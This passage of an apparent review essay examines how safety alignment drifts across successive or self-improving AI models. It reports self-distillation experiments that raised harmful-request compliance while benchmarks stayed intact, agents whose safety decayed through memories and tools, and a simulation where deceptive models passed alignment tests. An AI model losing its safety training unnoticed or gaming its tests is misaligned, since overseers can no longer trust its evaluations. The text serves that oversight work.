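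The researchers used 20 harmful requests that the starting models all refused or answered safely. The cue was a fixed phrase, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", which by itself didn't make the models more willing to comply. But the models' safety training weakened as the steps accumulated. When the teacher supplied the training answers and the cue was "Excellent", compliance with a separate set of 440 unsafe requests rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3, both with 14 billion parameters. When the student supplied the answers, compliance reached 47% to 57% with the same cue. Performance on mathematics and instruction-following tests stayed intact, so such tests wouldn't have revealed the problem.

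They also replaced the fixed phrase with comments from a simulated user who praised refusals and had instructions to accept them. Compliance of the Qwen3 model still rose from 31% to as much as 64%.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens, where much of a model's safety training has its effect. In their account, training builds this shift into the model, and the same cue then shifts the probabilities further. In support of this, the updated models differed from the original mainly in the first few tokens. The instruction "Do not help with my request" caused no such decline, presumably because it pushes those tokens towards a refusal. Larger models changed more, and the increase in compliance reached 64 percentage points for a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters.

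The results have several limits:

- The headline figures come from the point in training where compliance was highest among models that still gave coherent answers. With enough further training, the models produced nonsense.
- Randomly chosen harmless prompts didn't cause the effect. The researchers could produce it with harmless prompts only after searching for ones that pushed the model towards unsafe answers.
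- The experiments cover two model families, and the explanation is still a hypothesis.
- Nobody was training the models to become more capable, so the experiments don't show whether ordinary self-improvement has the same effect.

An agent can also carry mistakes from one task to the next without any change to its weights, through the memories and tools it has stored. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves through experience. They found that safety alignment deteriorated as agents accumulated memories, and that agents introduced security flaws when they created and reused tools. These problems also affected agents built on leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

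There is also weak evidence that drift levels off. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) took Qwen3-8B through up to 20 cycles of self-improvement on each of 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthfulness. They scored how far the model's output had moved from that of the initial model in meaning, wording, structure and overall distribution. The average score rose at first, then levelled off after three to five cycles, below a limit of 0.44. But the procedure stopped any run that crossed the limit, which helps keep the average below it. The score also rises when an answer changes for the better. The paper gives two incompatible figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks that converged.

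Successive commercial models don't show a uniform trend either. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer releases from four model families. The success rate of attacks meant to elicit harmful answers rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, but fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. Claude models remained the least harmful overall, and Pixtral models the most harmful. Developers change many things between releases and try to fix known faults, so comparing two releases can't isolate an error that one model passes to the next.

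### Checking against the original or the predecessor

Whether losses build up depends partly on which system each successor is compared with. Suppose the original heating program achieves a value of 100, and its engineers accept successors that are up to 1% worse. They can compare each successor either with the program it replaces or with the original. The table shows the lowest value each rule permits.

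| Generation | At most 1% below the predecessor | At most 1% below the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 90.4 | 99 |
| 69 | 50 | 99 |
| 100 | 36.6 | 99 |
| 459 | 1 | 99 |

Under the predecessor rule, the value after n generations can be as low as 100 × 0.99ⁿ, even though every test passed. The original rule keeps the permitted loss at 1.

Theorem 7 requires its agent to meet the standard only once, before the first change, so it describes neither rule. In both the theorem and the predecessor rule, no one compares the later program with the original standard. But the loss the theorem permits grows faster and faster, whereas the loss under the predecessor rule grows fastest at the start and slows as less remains to lose.

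The experiments on successive models have the same gap. In model collapse with replaced data, each model learns only from its predecessor. In recursive self-distillation, each teacher is the latest version of the model, and nothing in the training keeps it close to the first version. If compliance with harmful requests rose from 31% to 97% in 66 equal steps, a rule that let each model exceed its predecessor by one percentage point would allow every step. A rule that let each model exceed the original by one point would stop the rise at 32%.

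But these experiments don't test Theorem 7, because the training procedure determines the successor, rather than the model choosing one by estimating how much value each would achieve. The experiments show that small changes can add up in one direction, but they don't show that a nearly perfect chooser would permit this.

Comparing each generation with the original rather than its predecessor also makes gradual decline easier to detect. Suppose engineers test each generation on 1,000 questions, and the true share of acceptable answers starts at 90% and falls by one percentage point per generation. Chance typically changes the difference between two successive generations' results by about 1.4 points, so engineers who compare only those results will usually miss the decline. After ten generations, the share has fallen to 80%. This 10-point drop is about six times the typical chance difference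 between the tenth generation's result and the original's, so engineers who compare those two will almost certainly detect it.

The predecessor can still serve as the reference if the rule permits no net loss. Cai and colleagues' method, for example, requires every change to bring a verified gain. Engineers could also allow a smaller loss in each generation than in the one before, such as 1% in the first, a quarter of that in the second and a ninth of it in the third. The total then never exceeds about 1.64%, for the same reason that accumulating data limit the squared error. But by the tenth generation, engineers would have to detect a loss of 0.01%, which takes about 10,000 times as many test questions as detecting a loss of 1%.

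Comparing each successor only with the original program can miss a large decline. If the program improves from 100 to 150 and its next successor falls to 99, that successor still passes. Engineers can prevent this by also comparing each version with the best earlier one.

A fixed test can also become less reliable over many generations. An agent that tries many changes against the same questions will tend to keep those that happen to suit these questions. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) addresses this problem. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats models as a population that inherits traits and has to pass alignment tests. Most of its simulated strategies ended with deceptive models that scored well but had little true value. Only a combination of improving evaluators and adaptive tests produced significant gains on all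 three of the study's measures, including true value. These results depend on how the simulation represented deception and inheritance.

The evaluator can drift too, particularly if each model judges its own successor. An evaluator that has become slightly more lenient may approve a model that its predecessor would have rejected, and that model may then become the next evaluator. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes a similar effect, rather than measuring it, in an economic model where alignment drifts faster when AI systems verify other AI systems.

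Engineers therefore need to change the test questions without changing the standard. One way is to keep the original model's weights and run it on every new set of questions alongside the latest successor. People, or an evaluator whose reliability they have checked independently, can then judge both sets of answers by the same criteria. This becomes harder when successors take on tasks the original can't do, because its results no longer show what an acceptable answer would be.
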